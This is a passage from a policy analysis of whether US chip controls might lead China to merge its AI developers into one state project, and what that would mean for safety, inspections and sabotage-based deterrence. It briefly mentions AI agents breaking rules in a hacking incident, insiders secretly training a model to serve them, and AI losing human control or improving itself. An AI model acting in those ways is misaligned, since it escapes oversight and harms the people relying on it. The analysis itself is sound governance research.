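At least one prominent Chinese scientist has asked for something close to a single project. MERICS quotes Zhang Yunquan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a member of the national political advisory body, who complained that the rush to build hundreds of models had spread computing resources too thinly and delayed "sovereign-level" models. He wanted the state to form teams like those of "Two Bombs, One Satellite," the Mao-era program for nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. His reasoning, which was circulating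 by 2024, is almost exactly the argument from scarcity. More than two years later, Beijing had taken up the national computing network but had not publicly adopted the teams.

### What state money buys

State-linked investors bought into the leading private developers in 2026. DeepSeek had taken no outside money until June, when it raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in 20 billion yuan himself and kept control, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). A second round in the autumn included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* (The Information).

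Most of these shares are small, according to company records. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that the investors in the second round together hold 17.3 percent of DeepSeek through one partnership. China Mobile contributed about 7.7 percent of the money, so it indirectly holds about 1.3 percent of the company. Even if every investor in that round were a state body, together they would hold less than a fifth of DeepSeek.

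The state has a larger indirect interest in Moonshot. A Shenzhen investment fund owns 11.76 percent of the company, according to Sina's *全明星股东阵营！国家队集中入股* (2026). The national social security fund supplied 29.37 percent of that fund's money and a Shenzhen city fund supplied 22.03 percent, so together they indirectly own about 6 percent of Moonshot. Investors in such funds usually leave decisions to the fund manager.

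| Developer | State-linked investor | Approximate share of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.28% |
| DeepSeek | China Mobile | 1.3% |
| Moonshot | Social security fund and Shenzhen city fund, indirectly | 6% together |
| Kling, the video company Kuaishou's AI unit | National AI Industry Investment Fund | 1.1% |

The figures for the national AI fund come from 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), which also reports that the fund led Moonshot's July round. No other source has confirmed this. The fund invested 1.4 billion yuan in Kling, as TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026) also reports, and it owns part of iFlytek. A government preparing to back a single developer would be unlikely to invest in four.

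The fund has also spent slowly. Its disclosed investments in the first 21 months came to about 5.4 billion yuan out of 60 billion. If its companies had spent all of that on accelerators, they could have bought about 20,000 H100-equivalents at the $40,000 each used earlier. Two other national funds also invest in AI, one sponsored by the internet regulator and the finance ministry and the other by China Mobile. Each has its own portfolio and purposes. China Mobile, for instance, mostly invests in firms whose technology it can use.

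Small state shareholdings can give Beijing more influence than their size suggests. Singer and Sheehan note that state entities acquired board seats at some technology companies during the crackdown. A state shareholder may also learn about a developer's chips and plans sooner than a regulator would. But Beijing never needed shares to give Alibaba orders, so it probably gains more information and goodwill from them than power.

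Beijing has less need to control DeepSeek because its founder, Liang, already wants to build AGI. He repeatedly told investors in May that he remained committed to that goal, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). If China's leaders want AGI, a capable Chinese company is already pursuing it with other people's money.

Investment is plentiful. DeepSeek first sought 50 billion yuan in its second round and reportedly raised about 105.5 billion. *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) reports that Moonshot sought $1 billion to $2 billion in July, raised $3.5 billion, and planned to list in Hong Kong. Developers that can raise this much don't depend on the state for funding.

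The leading developers may depend on Beijing for chips. If DeepSeek spent half of its second funding round on accelerators, it could pay for about 196,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice what Huawei has at Horinger. But it can't easily buy that many while Huawei sells everything it makes and Nvidia's chips are hard to obtain. If officials decided which developers received Huawei's chips, they would have much more power over DeepSeek than a 1 percent shareholder would. Allocating chips this way would also move China firmly to the third of the five degrees of centralization, whereas buying shares doesn't move it to any of them.

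Some of the developers also share investors. Tencent, Meituan and the social media company Xiaohongshu have each invested in both DeepSeek and Moonshot. Shared investors might make a voluntary merger easier to negotiate. But an investor that backs two rivals may be protecting itself against the failure of either, and a merger would remove that protection.

### Limits on what leaves China

In July 2026 Chinese officials discussed limiting foreign access to China's best models and foreign funding for their developers. The possible controls covered model weights, training data and chip designs, according to *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026), published on 22 July. Five days later Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the world's largest open model. Any concern Beijing had about losing such models was not yet strong enough for it to stop that release.

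The commerce ministry took a more formal step on 16 October, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers putting restricted models on computers abroad but not foreign customers' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk reported that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

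These measures would give Beijing a say over who outside China can use a model, but not over each company's chips or training plans.

The draft might even make the chip shortage worse. A developer that wanted to run a restricted model in a rented Malaysian data center would presumably have to send the weights there, and might need a license to do so. If scarce compute were Beijing's main concern, it would be unlikely to make it harder for its companies to use a million H100-equivalents abroad, so officials seem to have had other worries when they wrote these rules.

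| Instrument | What it lets Beijing decide | Degree of centralization |
|---|---|---|
| Central Science and Technology Commission | National research priorities and disputes between ministries | None by itself, but it could order any of the five |
| State laboratories | How their own, mostly small, clusters are used | Fourth, on a small scale |
| Shares in DeepSeek, Moonshot and others | Little, unless they come with board seats | None |
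| Limits on foreign funding, discussed in July | Who may invest in a developer | None |
| Draft export controls | Which technologies may leave China | None |

In 2026, Beijing was increasing its influence over the leading developers mostly in ways that don't pool compute. Its case-by-case approval of Nvidia imports remains the main exception.

### Why chipmaking machines got a national project

One part of the AI supply chain, lithography, has come much closer to a Manhattan Project. Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength makes finer circuits possible. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep these machines out of China, and ASML has never sold one there.

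In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not yet produced working chips. The team included former ASML engineers, and some recruits worked under false names. Huawei coordinated a nationwide network of companies and state research institutes, with thousands of engineers. Reuters' sources compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. It was part of a chip strategy under Ding Xuexiang, the head of the science commission. The government wanted working chips from the machine by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more likely.

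Here foreign restrictions did lead to a secret, state-coordinated national effort, involving the same commission and company that a single AI project probably would. Beijing can therefore organize such an effort, which leaves open why model building, also subject to American controls, stayed in competing companies.

Part of the answer is that the lithography engineers had a known target. ASML's machine exists and its basic principles are public, so a planner can divide the work among teams for the light source, the mirrors and the moving stage that holds the silicon, and each team knows roughly what its part must do. Nobody has a comparable design for the best AI model of 2028. When the right method is uncertain, it is more valuable to have several companies try different ones, and riskier to order them all to follow a single plan.

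Another difference is that no Chinese company had an EUV machine business to lose, so Beijing could assign engineers and institutes to the project without taking anything from a profitable competitor. A merger of AI developers, by contrast, would disrupt services with hundreds of millions of users and wipe out much of the value that investors, including some state companies, have just paid for.

EUV machines also take much longer to bring to market than AI models. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, but chips made with its machines reached the market only in 2019. Few private investors would wait that long for a product that might never work, so probably only the Chinese state would have paid for China's attempt. An AI developer can release a new model within months and start charging for it. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue rose from $100 million in March 2026 to $300 million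 in June, according to Securities Times' *月之暗面35亿美元融资背后*.

Export controls also cut off EUV lithography machines more completely than AI chips. Chinese chipmakers could not buy an EUV machine or rent one in Malaysia, and they could not smuggle one in because it is the size of a bus and needs its maker's support. AI developers lost access to some chips but could still get others, and a company with a third of the chips it wants can train a smaller model. In lithography, there was no private effort that a limited supply of machines could keep going.

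Even here, the American restrictions were not the only cause. Beijing adopted its policy of building a complete domestic chip industry four years before Washington began campaigning against sales of EUV machines. Blocking those sales made the goal urgent and ruled out the easy alternative of buying from ASML. The restrictions probably explain the project's speed and secrecy better than they explain why it exists.

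AI development could come to look more like lithography. An American system with indisputable abilities would give Chinese planners a clearer target. A long chip shortage might leave at most one private developer at the frontier, so a national project would disrupt fewer businesses. Investors might also lose patience if training costs rose faster than sales, though in the autumn of 2026 they were offering DeepSeek about twice what it had first asked for. Huawei's role in the lithography project suggests that Beijing may prefer to let a private company coordinate the work instead of creating a state laboratory.

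### Telling scarcity from other causes

Beijing could take control of AI development for reasons that have little to do with chips. Officials might fear what a model can do, want to keep its workings secret from the United States, or want to stop valuable technology and people from leaving the country. Their motive would affect what they control and when.

| Cause | What Beijing would control first | When control should tighten |
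|---|---|---|
| Chip shortage | Chips and time on large clusters | After a loss of supply, such as the American rule of November 2026 |
| Danger from the models | Testing, release and use | After a model shows a dangerous ability, such as skill at hacking |
| Secrecy | Weights, researchers' travel and access to data centers | As Chinese models approach or overtake American ones |
| Loss of technology abroad | Exports, foreign investment and moves overseas | After foreign buyers or investors show interest |

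The 2026 measures fit the last three rows better than the first. Officials discussed limits on foreign access the same month Kimi K3 came close to the best American models and caused a sell-off in technology stocks. They proposed export controls three months later. Over the first nine months of the year, the official total of AI compute rose by 63 percent. Good chips were still scarce, but Beijing was tightening its control over models while the supply of compute was growing. This also matches the pattern Singer and Sheehan describe, in which success brings more control.

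In earlier cases, too, Beijing seems to have tightened its control for reasons other than a chip shortage. In August 2020, when Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China's commerce ministry put recommendation algorithms on its list of restricted exports. That was two years before the chip controls and had nothing to do with a shortage of accelerators. In early 2025, soon after DeepSeek's success, The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States, a measure that protects secrets but doesn't free any chips.

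A better test of the scarcity argument is which companies Beijing approaches first. If it needs chips, it should go to ByteDance and Alibaba, which have the most. If it wants to protect secrets, it should start with whoever has the best models, even a small company such as Moonshot that rents much of its compute. Ordering ByteDance to lend its training chips to a rival would be strong evidence for the scarcity argument, while taking control of DeepSeek and leaving ByteDance's clusters alone would be weak evidence.

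If large H200 sales resumed, they would also help distinguish scarcity from secrecy as a motive. A policy driven by secrecy, unlike one driven by scarcity, should stay in place, and it might become stricter if the extra chips made Chinese models better.

The causes can also work together, which makes them harder to separate. Suppose China's leaders bring AI research under state control in response to a dangerous model. They might supervise three companies if they have enough chips for three leading training runs, but merge the companies if they have enough for only one. If they merged them, security would explain why the state took control, and the chip shortage would explain why there was a single project.

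The November 2026 rule lets outsiders observe how Beijing reacts to a sudden loss of supply. If scarcity drives centralization, the NDRC or the science commission should start assigning Huawei's output to named developers during 2027, or reserve a large new cluster for one or two of them. If officials instead restrict the release of weights and the movement of researchers, and leave chips to whoever can pay for them, other motives are probably stronger. The test is imperfect because Beijing had begun tightening its own rules before the American rule took effect. Still, assigning chips to chosen developers would clearly depart from the measures Beijing proposed in October.

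## What a single Chinese project would mean for safety and for the chip controls

A decision to give one project most of China's advanced chips would affect other countries. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe three dangers in a US-China race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A country could lose the race, the rivalry could lead to war, and people could lose control of the systems they built. They add that China does not yet appear determined to pursue such a race. A merger of its leading developers would be a good reason to reconsider that judgment.

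Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single Western project with several. It finds it very unclear which would be better, but tentatively concludes that a single project would be worse because it would concentrate too much power. Some of its arguments apply to China with little change, but others assume that companies and institutions can resist the government.

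### The case that one project is more dangerous

If five equal Chinese developers merged, they could carry out a training run five times larger than any of them could alone, a jump equal to about 13 months of growth at the recent pace of leading runs. Researchers would have less time to study smaller models for warning signs before the larger one existed. The danger would be smaller if American developers had already built systems of that size, which is likely because China probably couldn't match the leading American developer even if it pooled all its chips.

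A stronger Chinese project would also leave American developers less time to stop and fix a problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If pooling resources cut that to three months, the United States could pause for only half as long before China caught up. Forethought likewise argues that a country with a larger lead has less need to hurry.

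Washington might respond to a single Chinese project by centralizing too. Forethought warns that a single Western project could prompt China to create one, and the same reasoning applies in reverse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares an American national project with today's light regulation and rates the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. It rates the risk of misuse as low under a national project, down from high, but the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule as high, up from medium. If a Chinese merger led to an American one, each country would have a reason to hurry because of the other's project.

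Secrecy would make faults harder to find. Forethought argues that competing developers have both the expertise and the incentive to expose one another's malpractice. Without competitors, a few insiders could more easily train a model to serve them secretly. This argument applies only partly to China, where companies have less freedom to accuse a state-backed rival in public. But many Chinese companies publish their model weights, so researchers anywhere can test the models. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that these releases also give American intelligence a view of laboratories that are hard to infiltrate. A closed national project would probably end both the outside testing and this source of intelligence.

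Outside scrutiny matters because AI systems already break rules. Rendall and colleagues cite an investigation that METR, an independent American evaluator, published in August 2026 after a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents. A secret Chinese project probably wouldn't allow such an outside investigation.

A national project might also give the armed forces first claim on its models. Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests, and states to favor systems that increase their power. Chinese companies must already assist the government when it asks, so a merger would change less in China than in the United States. Still, unlike ByteDance, a project without customers would need to please only officials. The party's science commission seems a more likely sponsor than the military.

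Forethought's main worry, concentrated power, is harder to apply to China. The Communist Party already dominates the country's courts, legislature and large companies, so a merger would remove fewer independent centers of power than it would in America. But fewer institutions could stop whoever controlled the project. Fear that the project's managers could become too powerful might also give Party leaders a reason to keep several developers.

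### The case that one project is safer

Competing companies have commercial reasons to release models quickly, even with less testing. A single project would have no domestic rival that might release first. But Forethought points out that teams inside one project can also race each other, and that companies sometimes compete to look more responsible. A government can also require every company to run the same tests. Beijing already regulates its developers closely, so it could slow them down without merging them.

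State control doesn't guarantee patience either, as the optimistic deadline for the lithography project suggests. A national AI project would still have American rivals, and officials who had promised results might not want to report delays.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that a country with one project could more easily slow down, because it would have fewer developers to coordinate. The gain would be smaller in China than in America, because Beijing can already give several companies the same order, as it did during the crackdown of 2020 to 2022. A single project would mainly make compliance easier to check.

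Leaders can stop a dangerous project only if they learn of the danger. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes several safeguards for an American project:

- engineers can trigger an emergency pause;
- people who disagree can have someone else present their case, so that they stay anonymous;
- a separate team estimates the risk at each stage;
- a board of technical experts has legal authority to block new training runs.

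Beijing could copy some of these easily. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an American alert system that cut the time for urgent intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, and a Chinese project could set up a similar system. A board that could overrule the party's leaders is much less likely. Engineers might also hesitate to report bad news about a project that those leaders had made a national priority. The leaders could therefore stop the project easily, but it would be harder for the people below them, who would probably notice a problem first.

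### Agreements and inspections

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the most dangerous AI development. Merging Chinese companies would give inspectors fewer organizations to deal with under such an agreement. Agreements with fewer parties are also easier to negotiate and change, and the proposal would limit the number of parties whose consent is needed for amendments. A merger would not reduce the number of parties, though, because they are governments.

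A single project might also give outsiders fewer sites to watch. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how large an AI data center must be before outsiders can find it.

| Size in H100-equivalents | How easily outsiders could find it |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide, though a determined state might manage it |
| 10,000 | Satellites can usually spot the large cooling equipment |
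| 1,000 | The cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | Everything fits in a 12-meter container |

The estimate for 10,000 comes from a single study and assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. Concealment makes detection less certain for sites of any size.

One enormous training site would be easy to find, but an agreement would also have to cover the chips elsewhere. If the project held half of the roughly 2.6 million H100-equivalents in China, the rest could form 13 clusters of 100,000. Scher and colleagues propose banning any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of its rated speed would pass that limit in about three days.

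Inspectors would need to know where nearly all the chips were. This would be easier if a single project moved the chips into a few declared buildings, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that inspectors could then cut the power to each building from a single point. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that countries could verify rules for data centers within a few years if they tried seriously. For example, they could install special monitoring hardware and set up a data center that both sides trusted to check results without revealing secrets.

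None of this requires a merger, since Beijing could open ten companies' data centers to inspectors just as it could open one project's. A merger also would not account for smuggled chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that governments can supervise advanced AI more easily while it depends on a few huge, visible sites. He warns that better methods of training across many sites would weaken this advantage. His argument for concentrated compute does not support a Chinese national project, because he prefers a joint project among allies to a national one, which he considers more adversarial and easier to misuse.

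### One visible site as a target

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will try to stop a rival from gaining sole control of superintelligence. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance would sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks at first and missiles later. Because each side would expect this, neither would try for dominance.

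Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three steps. It treats America as the leader and China as the saboteur, but says similar logic could apply with the roles reversed. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay the American project by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that America would back down. The chance of all three happening is about 25 percent.

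With the roles reversed, the first step looks weaker. The United States has far more compute, so it would have less reason to expect that a Chinese project would leave it powerless. If the probability of this step were 20 percent instead of 70, the total would fall to about 7 percent. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* answers doubts about deterrence by saying that states would see a rival's sole access to superintelligence as a threat to their existence. American leaders might well see it that way if China seemed close to sole access, but a project that was only catching up would not give China that.

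A single visible site would make deterrence easier in one respect, because Washington could watch it and, in an extreme case, attack it. *Superintelligence Strategy* favors data centers in remote places, where sabotage would endanger fewer civilians. Inner Mongolia would fit that description. Because the site would be exposed to attack, Beijing would have a reason to show that it was not preparing a sudden bid for dominance.

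For the same reason, Beijing might harden the site, hide it or divide it among several places. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect state-backed projects to have strong protection against cyberattacks. If sabotage short of war no longer worked, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine America or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless work. They think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

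False alarms are also a danger. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a nationwide cloud service. Analysts could make this kind of mistake if they read the national computing network's register of chips as evidence of a single training project. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the rules of such a confrontation would be far less clear than those governing nuclear weapons.

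### Four cases for the chip controls

If a single Chinese project would be dangerous, that is a reason to oppose the chip controls only if they make such a project more likely.

| | A single project is more harmful than several developers | A single project is not more harmful |
|---|---|---|
| The controls cause centralization | Counts against the controls, but the smaller total of chips counts in their favor | Centralization is no objection and may be a benefit |
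| The controls do not cause it | The controls limit how much compute a harmful project can gather | Centralization gives no reason to change the controls |

Only the top left case counts against the controls. The bottom left case supports them and best fits the views of Harithas and the AI Futures Project.

In the top left case, the controls raise the largest project's share of China's compute but reduce the total. They make that project bigger only if they raise its share by a larger factor than they reduce the total. Suppose the largest company would hold 20 percent of China's compute without the controls, and a national project would hold 50 percent with them. The national project would have about 1.3 million of today's 2.6 million H100-equivalents. If China had also received three million H200s, its total would be 5.6 million and the largest company would have about 1.1 million, so the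 controls would make the largest project slightly bigger. If China's total without the controls were more than 6.5 million, they would make the largest project smaller.

A secret project may be more harmful than an open one of the same size. Forethought thinks that how well a country designs and supervises its AI development matters more than whether it has one project or several. This makes the top left case more worrying, because a project that Beijing created in response to American pressure would probably be secretive and hostile to inspection, while one that began as part of an agreement might not be.

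The harm of a single project also counts against the controls only to the extent that they make such a project more likely. If, to use invented figures, they raised the chance from 10 to 20 percent, they would cause the extra harm in one future out of ten, while the smaller total would matter in all ten. The controls would then do more harm than good only if the extra harm of a single project were more than ten times the average benefit of the smaller total.

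The benefit of the chip controls is hard to measure. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party says China's lack of chipmaking equipment has led to weaker chips, dependence on foreign cloud services and less capable models, but it also finds gaps in the rules and their enforcement. Even a real American lead improves safety only if developers use some of it to proceed more cautiously. If they go faster instead, the controls may still have military value but do little to prevent a loss of control over AI.

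The controls also have a safety drawback that doesn't depend on centralization. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility that they push China to build its own chip supply chain, which would make it harder to get monitoring features into future chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's plan for tracking new chips relies on the small number of companies that make advanced chips and memory, most of them outside China. If China makes more of its own chips, any agreement will depend more on Beijing's cooperation.

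### Whether easing the controls would undo centralization

Easing the controls could end some kinds of centralization fairly quickly. If ministries were rationing chips only because of a shortage, a larger supply would give them less reason to continue. A state-built cluster could open to more companies once its first users could buy chips elsewhere.

A merger would be much harder to reverse. Researchers would have changed employers, investors would have lost or sold their shares, and the companies might have discontinued their old products. The officials running the project would have reason to defend it. Beijing might also keep the project as insurance, knowing that Washington could tighten the rules again. If the project's purpose were secrecy, access to more chips would give Beijing little reason to end it.

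New chips could even make the project larger. Suppose it holds 1.3 million of China's 2.6 million H100-equivalents when Washington allows the sale of 500,000 H200s. The project's share would fall from 50 to 42 percent if private companies received all the new chips, but if the project received them all, its share would rise to 58 percent and its compute would grow by more than a third. Beijing would decide who received them, because it licenses the imports. Easing the controls is therefore more likely to help if it happens before a merger, though even then Beijing might refuse the chips, as it did with many of Nvidia's.

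Washington could instead offer chips in return for inspections. Belfield proposes an agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only countries with internationally certified oversight of advanced AI could import the best chips. Such a deal could make a Chinese project less secret, which would remove much of the danger, though it would not break the project up. Beijing would have less reason to accept as Huawei's output grew, so the offer would be most effective while China was still short of chips.
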